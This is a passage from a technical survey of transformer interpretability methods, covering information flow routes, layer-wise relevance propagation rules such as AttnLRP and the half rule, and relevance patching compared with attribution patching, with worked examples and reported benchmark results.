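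In one small cluster, 823 of the 826 tokens were the first full stop in their text. The heads and MLPs in most layers contributed almost nothing at these tokens, so each token's state passed through those layers nearly unchanged. For later tokens, the first full stop played much the same role as the special token that opens every text. This happened even in "St. Thomas", where the full stop does not end a sentence. A contrast template would probably not have revealed this, because someone would first have had to suspect that the full stop was special.

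Ferrando and Voita also compared heads across web text, computer code, arithmetic and four languages. The most important heads for addition were among the least important on web text, and the heads for code and for non-English text differed from both of these groups. Addition and subtraction shared most of their heads, though a few were active for only one of them. They found heads specific to non-English text, but none specific to a single language.

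Ferrando and Voita also broke down the weight matrices of some of these heads into their main directions and looked at which tokens each direction promotes. One head that was active on code promoted words such as "Xcode" and "iPhone", and heads active on non-English text promoted tokens from several other languages. This is useful independent support because it uses the weights rather than activity on particular texts. It does not show that the model needs these heads for code or translation, since Ferrando and Voita did not ablate them.

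### The released tool and later studies

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents software that draws the routes for any sentence. Users can adjust the threshold to make the graph denser or sparser. Clicking on an attention edge shows which heads carried it, and clicking on an MLP shows the neurons that contributed most to its output. The neuron view partly makes up for treating MLPs as whole blocks, although the routes still do not trace individual neurons back to their inputs. The tool supports GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, and Tufanov and colleagues tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters. They emphasize its speed, reporting that it runs about 100 times as fast as typical patching methods.

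Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, used IFR to compare how models process English and Chinese. They ran IOI in both languages on BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, and compared how often each head appeared in the routes. The frequencies correlated at 0.72 between the two languages. As a control, they compared English IOI with an unrelated English task, putting verbs in the past tense, and got 0.48. The gap suggests that the model reuses the IOI circuit across languages. The correlation between the unrelated tasks probably reflects the generic heads that IFR finds in almost any text.

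Zhang and colleagues also used path patching, and observed that IFR tends to find "more generic components and larger circuits". They relied on IFR where patching was impractical. Patching on a past-tense task requires a matched pair of verb forms, such as "walk" and "walked", which Chinese verbs lack. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small multilingual model, path patching on English identified head 19.4, which promotes past-tense verbs. IFR showed that this head was often active in English but not in Chinese, while head 21.3, which helps copy the verb itself, was active in both.

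They then tested these roles by ablation, because IFR had shown only where the heads were active. Ablating the copying heads lowered past-tense verbs in English by an average of 142 places in the model's ranking of next tokens, and verbs in Chinese by 202. Ablating the past-tense heads hardly changed the rank of the correct English verb, but present-tense verbs rose by 83 places.

Because IFR needs little compute, it is also practical for studying a model at many points during training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) applied it to 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B and to the finished model, using factual sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". They counted a head as active if it appeared in the routes for more than 10% of the relevant tokens, and an MLP as active if it appeared for more than 90%.

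The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Of the original 113, 94 were general heads, active across the whole sentence. By the end, 99 heads were active only for the answers to particular facts, up from 11. Hakimi and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model starts with general-purpose heads and later develops specialized ones. The counts fit this interpretation, but they measure how many heads supply a noticeable part of the next state, which may differ from how many are necessary for recalling the facts.

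They also report that the fact-specific heads changed the most. Only about a fifth of the heads that had this role in either the last snapshot or the finished model had it in both. But the last snapshot came after 838 billion tokens of training and the finished model after about 2.7 trillion, so the low overlap could reflect gradual change over a long period.

*Attention as a Routing Graph* (Aquin Labs, 2026) traces attention in a single pass to build a small subgraph aimed at the answer. It then tests the subgraph by breaking its routes and comparing the damage with the damage from breaking random routes. On IOI and a copying task, breaking the selected routes did more damage in several models, though the subgraphs recovered only part of the behaviour.

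## Layer-wise relevance propagation rules for transformers

Unlike information flow routes, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from one chosen score at the model's output, usually a logit or the difference between two logits. It works backward layer by layer to the input, dividing the score among the components that produced it. Each component's share is its relevance. For example, if the score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and these logits are 15 and 12, the backward pass starts with 15 at "Mary" and −12 at "John". The relevance in every earlier layer should also sum to 3.

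Researchers designed LRP to explain image classifiers pixel by pixel. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to measure the relevance of attention heads, and stopped the backward pass at the layer under study instead of continuing to the input. LRP is useful for finding circuits because it also scores intermediate layers. One backward pass gives a relevance to every entry of every activation, and summing the entries of a head's output gives that head's relevance.

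### Linear layers

In a linear layer, each input gets relevance in proportion to what it contributed in the forward pass. If input i has the activation xᵢ and the weight wᵢⱼ to output j, then

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

where zⱼ is the output's value and Rⱼ is its relevance. The table works through a layer with two inputs, two outputs and no biases.

| | Output A | Output B | Relevance of the input |
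|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of input 1 | 6 | 1 | 6/4 · 2 + 1/3 · 3 = 4 |
| Contribution of input 2 | −2 | 2 | −2/4 · 2 + 2/3 · 3 = 1 |
| Value of the output | 4 | 3 | |
| Relevance of the output | 2 | 3 | |

The relevance totals 5 across the outputs and 5 across the inputs. The same rule covers the residual stream, because addition is a linear layer whose weights are all 1. Each component gets a share of the relevance of each entry in the stream, in proportion to what it added to that entry.

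If the contributions to output A were 6 and −5.9, they would nearly cancel, and the relevance of 2 would be split into shares of 120 and −118. The ε-rule limits such shares by adding a small number ε, with the same sign as zⱼ, to the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the shares would be 60 and −59. These sum to 1 instead of 2, so ε has absorbed half of the relevance. In practice, ε is usually far smaller and absorbs very little.

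The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. With w⁺ for a weight that is positive, and 0 in place of one that is negative,

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ xₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) ] · Rⱼ

For output A, assuming positive inputs, setting γ = 1 doubles the positive contribution from 6 to 12 and leaves the negative one at −2. The relevance of 2 then splits into 2.4 and −0.4, instead of 3 and −1. With a very large γ, the split would approach 2 and 0.

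The γ-rule reduces noise in image models. Achtibat and colleagues tested explanations of a vision transformer by deleting parts of the image in order of relevance, and switching from the ε-rule to the γ-rule raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06. They saw no such noise in language models, so they use the ε-rule there. This helps with finding circuits, because the γ-rule shrinks the negative relevance that identifies heads working against the answer.

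### LRP as a modified gradient

A program does not have to carry out these divisions. Suppose that the relevance of each output is its value times its gradient, Rⱼ = zⱼgⱼ. Ordinary backpropagation computes the gradient of input i as gᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ. Multiplying by the input's activation gives

xᵢgᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

which is the linear rule with ε = 0. Since the gradient version never divides by zⱼ, it needs no ε for stability.

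For nonlinear operations, input times gradient usually gives the wrong total. The remedy is to rewrite each of them so that its value stays the same but its gradient changes. PyTorch, the software library that most researchers use, has a function called detach that returns a number unchanged but makes backpropagation treat it as a constant. With const( ) for a detached quantity, these rewrites are enough for a language model:

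| Operation | Rewritten form | Where the relevance goes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function g(z) | z · const(g(z) / z) | All to the input z |
| Normalization | (x − mean) / const(√(variance + ε)) | Divided as in a linear layer |
| Attention with frozen weights | Σ const(weight) · value | All to the values |
| Product ab, as in a gated MLP | ½ab + const(½ab) | Half to a and half to b |

*XAI for Transformers* introduced this trick for normalization and attention. Arras and colleagues later proved, rule by rule, that modified gradients give the same relevance as the explicit formulas. They also found the modified gradients faster. For AttnLRP, their code ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original library, LXT, on BERT-base and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B. LXT's documentation also describes its explicit version as slow.

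### Activation functions and normalization

An activation function has one input and one output, so the identity rule passes all the relevance to the input. For SiLU, this is the same as freezing σ(z). With input times the ordinary gradient, relevance can be lost. For example, at an input of about −1.28, SiLU outputs −0.28 but its gradient is zero, so nothing that fed into the neuron would receive relevance from it.

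The gradient fails more seriously in normalization. For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). If the score is the first entry of the result, 0.6, raising the 3 raises the score, and raising the 4 lowers it by making the vector longer. Input times gradient gives 0.384 to the 3 and −0.384 to the 4, for a total of zero. Treating the length as a constant instead gives the whole 0.6 to the 3 and nothing to the 4.

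*XAI for Transformers* derives how much of the total survives layer normalization when the divisor is not frozen:

total relevance of the inputs = ε / (ε + variance) · total relevance of the outputs

The small constant ε keeps the normalization from dividing by zero. If the variance is 1 and ε is 0.000001, about a millionth of the total relevance is left, because the individual scores cancel almost exactly. In GPT-2 and Llama, this loss would occur at the start of the backward pass, because no residual connection goes around the final normalization. Achtibat and colleagues later derived the frozen divisor from deep Taylor decomposition, with zero as the reference point, so the rule has a justification beyond restoring the total.

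### Attention with frozen weights

A single head with two positions to attend to is enough to show the problem with attention. Let the attention scores be 2 and 0, so that the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and let the values be 5 and 1. The output is

0.88 · 5 + 0.12 · 1 = 4.52

Suppose that the head's relevance is also 4.52. Freezing the weights makes the head linear in its values, which get 4.40 and 0.12.

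If the attention weights aren't frozen, input times gradient still assigns 4.40 and 0.12 to the values, but it also assigns relevance to the query and keys, because changing them would change the weights. The query gets 0.84 and the keys together get another 0.84, which raises the total from 4.52 to 6.20. The excess of 1.68 is twice the covariance between the attention scores and the values, which matches the general result in *XAI for Transformers*. A head therefore looks more important than its output warrants when its scores and values vary together, and less important when they vary in opposite directions.

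*XAI for Transformers* tested the two frozen quantities separately on text classifiers. Each test started with a sentence of only "unknown" tokens and restored the real ones, starting with the most relevant. If the explanation is good, the model's confidence in the correct class should rise quickly as tokens are restored. The table gives the area under this confidence curve, where higher is better.

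| Method | IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.516 |
| Input times gradient | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 |
| Frozen attention only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 |
| Frozen normalization only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 |
| Both | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 |

Most of the improvement came from freezing the normalization divisor. Freezing the attention weights helped a little on two of these datasets and hurt slightly on the third. The experiments therefore support freezing the divisor much more strongly than freezing the attention weights, although later papers usually do both.

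The paper also checked whether the inputs' relevance scores summed to the output. With both rules, the sums were close to the output, and biases probably caused the remaining gaps. With input times gradient, the sums were not close, and for a transformer that classified handwritten digits, they were almost anticorrelated with the predicted digit's score.

These experiments kept the ordinary gradients of the MLPs' activation functions. Arras and colleagues date the first LRP implementation for a complete transformer to 2023.

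### The half rule for gated MLPs

GPT-2's MLPs need only the identity rule and the linear rule. The gated MLPs in Llama also multiply two linear transformations of the input, after applying SiLU to one of them:

h(x) = s · (W_gate x) · (W_up x)

Each W is a weight matrix, the products are elementwise, and s is the factor σ(W_gate x) from SiLU. Freezing s removes one nonlinearity, but the input x still appears twice in h.

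Arora and colleagues use this to derive the half rule. If the input is scaled by a number α while s stays fixed, both linear terms scale by α, so

h(αx) = α²h(x)

This makes h homogeneous of degree 2. Differentiating both sides with respect to α gives

x · ∇h(αx) = 2αh(x)

and setting α = 1 leaves

x · ∇h(x) = 2h(x)

Input times gradient therefore assigns relevance equal to twice the MLP's output. For a single neuron with x = 1, W_gate = 2, W_up = 3 and s = 0.88, the output is 5.28 and input times gradient is 10.56. The half rule reduces this to 5.28.

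The error would double at every gated MLP on a route. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, so a route through all of its MLPs would be counted 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times, while a route that stayed in the residual stream would be counted once. Components in early layers have more MLPs after them, so their scores would be inflated the most, which would change the ranking used to choose a circuit's nodes.

With frozen attention, frozen normalization and the half rule, the whole model conserves relevance apart from biases. Arora and colleagues point out that the scores are therefore guaranteed to sum to the output, as with integrated gradients, but without the many backward passes that method requires.

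### AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues object that a frozen attention pattern leaves part of the model unexplained. Their method, AttnLRP, treats the multiplication of weights and values like any other product and gives half of the relevance to each. With A for the weight that position j puts on position i, V for the values and O for the head's output, the weight's share is

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε) · R(Oⱼₚ)

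where p runs over the entries of the value vector. The values get the other half by the same formula, summed over j instead of p.

The relevance of the weights then has to pass through softmax. AttnLRP uses

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ Σₖ R(sₖ))

where x holds the attention scores and s the weights. This is the ordinary input times gradient, so the code needs no modification at this step. Finally, each attention score is a sum of products of query and key entries, and AttnLRP divides each product equally between the two.

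In the two-position head above, the values receive relevance of 2.20 and 0.06, and the weights receive the same amounts. Only 0.42 of the weights' 2.26 passes through softmax, and it is split equally between the query and the keys. The table compares this with the other two treatments.

| Treatment | Values | Query and keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 4.52 | 1.68 | 6.20 |
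| Frozen attention | 4.52 | 0 | 4.52 |
| AttnLRP | 2.26 | 0.42 | 2.68 |

AttnLRP loses 1.84 here, or 41% of the head's relevance, all of it at softmax. Achtibat and colleagues regard this relevance as preserved in softmax's built-in bias, since LRP has always let biases keep some relevance. They also accepted the loss because earlier LRP variants that forced the scores to add up at softmax became numerically unstable in their preliminary experiments.

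The analogy with a bias makes the loss consistent with the rest of LRP, but the loss still harms circuit finding. If both values in the example were 5, the attention pattern would not affect the output, and the scores would correctly get no relevance. AttnLRP would still send half of the relevance to the weights, where it would vanish, leaving only half for the values. Information that moves through the values of three heads in succession keeps one-eighth of the relevance it would have with frozen attention, whereas information that stays in the residual stream keeps all of it. The rule that lets AttnLRP credit queries and keys therefore also makes it understate what heads carry from one position to another.

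AttnLRP still did better than the frozen version in tests on input tokens. For LLaMA 2, Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two curves. For Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL, they checked how often the most relevant token was inside the annotated answer to a question.

| Method | LLaMA 2, IMDB | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answer found | Flan-T5, answer found |
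|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |
| Frozen attention | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |

The gap was largest on Mixtral, which uses a softmax to choose which MLPs process each token and has gated MLPs. Achtibat and colleagues attribute much of AttnLRP's advantage there to these nonlinear parts outside attention. On Flan-T5, where they say the difference lies in standard attention layers, the gap was only three percentage points. When You and colleagues compared relevance with the effect of deleting each token separately, the frozen version came closer to that effect than AttnLRP did.

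Achtibat and colleagues also used the method to find important neurons in Phi-1.5, a small language model. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which the model completes with "Arctic", one of the most relevant neurons was neuron 3948 in layer 17. It responds most strongly to texts about cold weather, and its output weights promote words such as "freezing". When they switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron associated with sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store".

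The neuron's output weights are good evidence that it relates to cold. The manipulation adds less evidence, because amplifying a neuron for sweets might have produced the candy store whether or not the first neuron was on.

### Which rules find the subject of a sentence

Arras and colleagues compared the two forms of LRP with each other, and with ALTI-Logit and two gradient methods. They used about 28,600 sentences from Wikipedia in which the model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. Each sentence has one to four nouns of the opposite grammatical number between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet". A grammatical parser marked the subject, which should be the main evidence for the correct verb form.

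For each correct prediction, the explained quantity was the logit of the predicted verb form minus the logit of the other form. The table shows how often the two tokens with the highest relevance included one from the subject.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | not tested | 86.7% | 88.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
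| LRP, frozen attention | 68.8% | 56.0% | 73.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 64.1% | 70.5% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| Gradient size | 77.5% | 55.5% | 59.2% | 57.9% | 28.3% | 27.5% |
| Input times gradient | 29.2% | 21.2% | 26.2% | 32.1% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 8.0% | 27.7% | 27.7% | 24.1% | 24.1% |

Input times gradient was close to random on GPT-2 and not much better on Llama, so the rules make a large difference. No set of rules was best on every model. AttnLRP did best on Llama and at least as well as any other method on BERT, but on GPT-2 it did worse than both ALTI-Logit and the frozen version. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference between model families.

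Gated MLPs may be part of the reason. AttnLRP and the older form of LRP have different rules for products in general, so on Llama they may differ in the MLPs as well as in attention. But AttnLRP also beat the frozen version on BERT, which has no gated MLPs. This comparison did not test frozen attention together with the half rule, which would help separate the two effects.

Two further measures, the rank of the subject and its share of the positive relevance, mostly gave similar results. Even the best method on each model put only about a quarter to two-fifths of the positive relevance on the subject. The last measure was based on the assumption that the subject should have positive relevance and every other token zero or negative relevance. The LRP methods did worse than random scores on this measure, so Arras and colleagues conclude that the assumption was wrong. Positive relevance on a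 word therefore does not show that the word is the evidence for the prediction, which is a reason for caution in interpreting the sign of a small score.

The annotations can change the result considerably. Ferrando and colleagues built a similar test for ALTI-Logit, but its annotations marked the first subject in a sentence as the right answer even when that subject belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on this test with GPT-2 small, on a scale where 1 means always ranking the subject first. With corrected annotations, it scored 0.81.

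This comparison also covers only the input. Information about the subject can reach the verb's position through many heads and MLPs, so a method could identify the right word but credit the wrong components.

### Relevance for positions

A token's representation depends on where it stands as well as on which word it is. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector P to each word's embedding E, and the linear rule divides the relevance between them without difficulty. If z is the sum, position gets

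R(P) = P / (P + E + ε) · R(z)

Bakish and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) extended this to rotary position embeddings, which Llama and many other models use. These rotate the queries and keys instead of adding a vector, so there is no separate vector to receive relevance. Bakish and colleagues therefore treat the rotation as an input and give it half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. This works only if relevance reaches the queries and keys, so they built their method on AttnLRP. With frozen attention, rotary positions would always get zero relevance.

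They also keep a separate positional score for each layer and discard the negative parts before summing the scores across layers. They tested the method on LLaMA 2 7B with IMDB reviews, both by restoring tokens starting with the most relevant and by removing tokens starting with the least relevant. In the table, a higher area and a lower error are better.

| Method | Restoring, area | Restoring, error | Removing, area | Removing, error |
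|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 | 0.777 | 6.548 |
| Position only | 0.771 | 6.792 | 0.771 | 6.823 |
| Words and positions | 0.796 | 6.521 | 0.790 | 6.325 |
| Words and positions, without separate layer scores | 0.759 | 7.124 | 0.758 | 7.158 |

Relevance from positions alone did almost as well as AttnLRP, which is surprising for a task that depends on the sentiment of words. A likely reason is that the positional score collects relevance from every query and key, which depend on the words as well as their positions.

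The last row suggests that much of the improvement came from how the scores were added up. Without the separate layer scores, the combined method did worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures. Bakish and colleagues prove that their rules conserve relevance, but the final result does not, because negative parts are then discarded. On LLaMA 3 8B, the combined method outperformed AttnLRP by about 3% in area on multiple-choice questions and by about 0.5% on next-token prediction.

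For finding circuits, the useful part is the separate scoring of positions and words within each layer. These scores could help distinguish heads that attend to the previous token, whatever it is, from heads that attend to a particular word. Bakish and colleagues did not test this.

### Rules for individual operations

Most LRP software works at the level of whole modules, such as an attention block or a normalization layer, so every new architecture needs new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Its system, DynamicLRP, applies these rules to the graph of operations that PyTorch already records for computing gradients, without changing the model's code.

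The gradient of a sum does not depend on the numbers added, so PyTorch does not store them, but an explicit LRP rule needs them to calculate each one's share of the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones dividing the relevance, continues backward until it finds stored values from which it can recompute the missing numbers, and then completes the postponed steps. Lee and Millan Arias call the record of a postponed division a promise. The modified-gradient approach avoids this problem because it never calculates the shares explicitly, but it requires editing the model's nonlinear operations first.

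DynamicLRP had a rule for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2, the speech model Whisper and Mamba, which is not a transformer. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 when Lee and Millan Arias deleted image patches in order of relevance. DynamicLRP processed 9.7 images per second, compared with 6.0 for AttnLRP, but used more memory (1.6 GB compared with 0.96 GB). On questions about short texts, the token it scored as most relevant was inside the annotated answer 93.7% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large.

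Nearly every operation has a rule, but it may not be the right one. In the vision test, Lee and Millan Arias set γ separately for two types of layer and chose to skip softmax, so the result still depended on decisions specific to that model.

Another rule for additions splits relevance in proportion to each term's absolute size. If two components add 6 and −2 to the residual stream and the result has a relevance of 4, this rule assigns them 3 and 1, while the usual linear rule assigns them 6 and −2. Because a transformer's residual stream is a series of such additions, the absolute-size rule could make a head that lowers the right answer's logit look like one that raises it.

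## Relevance patching

LRP describes a single run of the model, giving each node a share of the score that the model actually produced. Patching measures something else, namely how far the score moves when a node takes its activation from a contrast input. Relevance patching (RelP), the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, combines the two. It keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

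attribution patching: estimated effect(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n

RelP: estimated effect(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ρ(n)

As before, x is the original input, x′ is the contrast input and L is the task score. Both methods calculate the coefficient on the original input and average the results over many pairs of inputs. The coefficient ρ(n) is the number (or vector) by which LRP multiplies a node's activation to get its relevance:

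R(n) = n(x) · ρ(n)

In code, the programmer rewrites the nonlinear operations, and backpropagation then returns ρ as the gradient. RelP therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe the coefficient as a filter for which parts of an activation count as relevant. Suppose a head's output changes by (2, 5) between the two sentences and ρ is (0.3, 0). The estimated effect is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the second entry adds nothing however much it changes. An ordinary gradient also filters activations, but it includes the node's influence on every downstream normalization divisor and on the gating factor inside every downstream activation function. RelP leaves out these effects. They are real, but the gradient measures them for a tiny change and may misestimate them for the large changes that patching often makes.

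### Where plain gradients fail

Layer normalization is the clearest case, because its gradient is zero in the direction of the vector it normalizes. Nanda explains that the estimate therefore misses any part of a patch that points along the residual stream. The resulting error is large when the patch replaces the whole residual stream, but small for one head's output, because two unrelated vectors with hundreds of entries are usually almost perpendicular. Nanda had expected attribution patching to be nearly perfect for the residual stream close to the output, where little computation remains, but found that layer normalization made it inaccurate there too.

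A small example shows the size of the error. Let the residual stream be (3, 4) on the original input and (−3, 4) on the contrast input. The score is the first entry divided by the vector's length, which is 5 in both cases. Patching moves the score from 0.6 to −0.6, an effect of −1.2. The gradient at the original vector is (0.128, −0.096), so attribution patching estimates −6 · 0.128 = −0.77. RelP holds the divisor at 5 and gets −6/5 = −1.2, the same as patching.

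RelP works here because the two vectors have the same length. If the contrast vector were (6, 8), normalization would cancel the difference and patching would have no effect. Attribution patching would correctly estimate 0, while RelP would estimate 3/5 = 0.6. Freezing the divisor therefore works best when the contrast input changes the direction of the residual stream much more than its length, which is plausible for two sentences that differ only in their names. Nanda had already suggested freezing the divisor in attribution patching, provided the model doesn't use normalization to compute anything important.

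The first MLP in GPT-2 small, usually called MLP0, is another weak point. Later layers often use its output where one would expect them to use the token's embedding, so Nanda regards it as an extended embedding. A patch there replaces the representation of "John" with that of "Mary". The vocabulary has about 50,000 separate tokens, and there is little reason to expect the model's behaviour to change linearly between two of them. The change also passes through the activation functions of all the later MLPs.

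GPT-2's activation function, GELU, works much like SiLU. Its gradient is close to zero at an input of z = −0.75, so if a patch raises z to 1, attribution patching predicts almost no change, even though the output rises by 1.01. RelP's coefficient at −0.75 is 0.23, which gives an estimate of 1.75 · 0.23 = 0.40. That is still much too low, but high enough to keep the neuron from looking irrelevant.

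For very small patches, the gradient's estimate is more accurate than RelP's, because only the gradient's becomes exact as the change in activation shrinks towards zero. Using RelP therefore assumes that the patches researchers care about are large.

Later work supports the idea that the error arises downstream of the patched node. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole network's response to that neuron. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction. RelP at least acts on the downstream part of the network, since it changes the treatment of every normalization and activation function between the node and the output.

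Zhang and Wang list RelP as an alternative but did not test it. Their own remedy keeps the gradient and adds a second-order term:

estimated effect = δ · ∂L/∂n + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in activation and H holds the second derivatives of the score. Researchers can also split the patch into K smaller steps and correct each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². With five steps, this cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. RelP has no such bound, and its score doesn't show when a frozen quantity would have changed a lot.

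### Rules for each model family

RelP can use any set of LRP rules, so someone has to choose them for each architecture. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues made these choices:

| Rule | GPT-2 and Pythia | Qwen2 and Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the normalization divisor | Yes | Yes |
| Identity rule for activation functions | Yes | Yes |
| Linear rule with ε = 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Half rule for products | No, because their MLPs have no gates | Yes |
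| Freeze the attention weights | No | No |

The paper's general list of rules for transformers includes frozen attention, but the experiments used ordinary gradients through the whole attention calculation, including softmax, as the last row shows. This lets RelP credit the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit for steering attention, which methods with frozen attention weights cannot do.

Leaving attention unfrozen also means that the scores do not obey conservation. This matters less than in ordinary LRP, because RelP is meant to match the effects of patching, which need not add up to a fixed total either. RelP also has the weaknesses of gradients inside attention, which is a more practical drawback. Nanda warns that the estimate can fail when an important attention weight starts very close to 0 or 1, where softmax is nearly flat, and the rules in the table do not correct this.

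Arora and colleagues developed the same method at about the same time and adopted the name RelP, but their version freezes the attention weights. RelP therefore refers to two variants that can score the same head differently, and evidence for one only indirectly supports the other.

### Correlation with activation patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the estimates on IOI. They built 100 pairs of prompts from three sentence templates, swapping the subject and the indirect object to make each contrast input. They ran activation patching, attribution patching and RelP on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs for every pair. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the true effects, measured by activation patching, and the estimates from each of the other two methods, where 1 means a perfect linear match.

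The test covered eight models: three sizes of GPT-2, two of Pythia, two of Qwen2, and Gemma 2 2B. The table gives results for six of them. Each cell lists the correlation for attribution patching, then for RelP.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
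| Pythia-410M | 0.501, 0.948 | 0.879, 0.903 | 0.695, 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717, 0.981 | 0.933, 0.965 | 0.684, 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |

Across the eight models, RelP matched activation patching better than attribution patching did in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where attribution patching was already very accurate. On average, RelP raised the correlation with activation patching from 0.48 to 0.93 for MLP outputs and from 0.61 to 0.84 for the residual stream. The average for attention outputs rose from 0.82 to 0.91, but most of that increase came from GPT-2 large and Qwen2-7B. In the other six models, the two methods differed by about 0.03 or less.

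Much of the large jump in Pearson correlation from 0.006 to 0.956 in GPT-2 large may come from better estimates for a single layer. Pearson correlation depends heavily on extreme values, so if one MLP has a far larger effect than the others, a bad estimate for it can bring the correlation close to zero even when the remaining estimates are good. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that RelP was much closer to patching at MLP0 in both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large. An improvement limited to MLP0 would still be valuable, since overlooking or exaggerating that layer would distort any circuit that included MLPs. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all double the true effects would get a perfect score. They would rank the nodes correctly but overstate how much each one matters.

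The Qwen2-7B result is more worrying, because RelP's scores account for only 30% to 39% of the variation in the patching effects (the squared correlations). The rules are probably not the cause, since Qwen2-0.5B used the same ones and its correlations were at least 0.92 everywhere. Model size may be the cause. In all three families with more than one model, the largest model had the family's lowest RelP correlations for both the residual stream and MLP outputs. But Qwen2-7B was the only model tested with more than 3 billion parameters, so the effect of size is hard to separate from some peculiarity of that model.

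The comparison also used the simplest form of attribution patching. Kramár and colleagues had already found two kinds of failure that make this form miss important nodes, and changed the method to address both. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite the improved version but did not test it, so RelP's lead over the best gradient-based estimate could be smaller than the lead shown in the table.

### Feature circuits in Pythia-70M

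Matching patching effects one at a time does not guarantee a good circuit, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits for subject-verb agreement. The nodes in these circuits were features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. These patterns, called features, are often easier to interpret than neurons. The part of the activation that an SAE fails to reproduce becomes an extra "error" node.

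The sentences followed three templates, such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". The researchers used 300 sentences to find the circuits and 100 others to test them. They kept every node that scored above a threshold, and varied the threshold to get circuits of different sizes. They left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation because early layers mostly process particular words, which may not recur in the test sentences.

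RelP's feature circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with 10 steps, although RelP uses a single backward pass instead of 10. When the nodes were neurons, or when the researchers removed the error nodes for attention and MLPs, RelP's circuits were somewhat more faithful.

About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. Completeness, the share of performance that survives ablating the circuit itself, should be close to zero. Ablating a few features severely damaged performance, while similar damage required ablating hundreds of neurons. However, removing the error nodes in the residual stream also badly disrupted performance, so the feature circuits depended on parts of the activations that the SAEs did not explain, regardless of the scoring method.

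Pythia-70M is very small, and the problems with gradients tend to grow with depth, so a tie on it is weak evidence about larger models. Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, where their frozen-attention version beat 10-step integrated gradients in almost every setting, but not for SAE features in the residual stream.

### Other tasks

All the correlations with activation patching come from IOI, a task that depends mainly on attention heads moving names. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied RelP to six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, and compared it with EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

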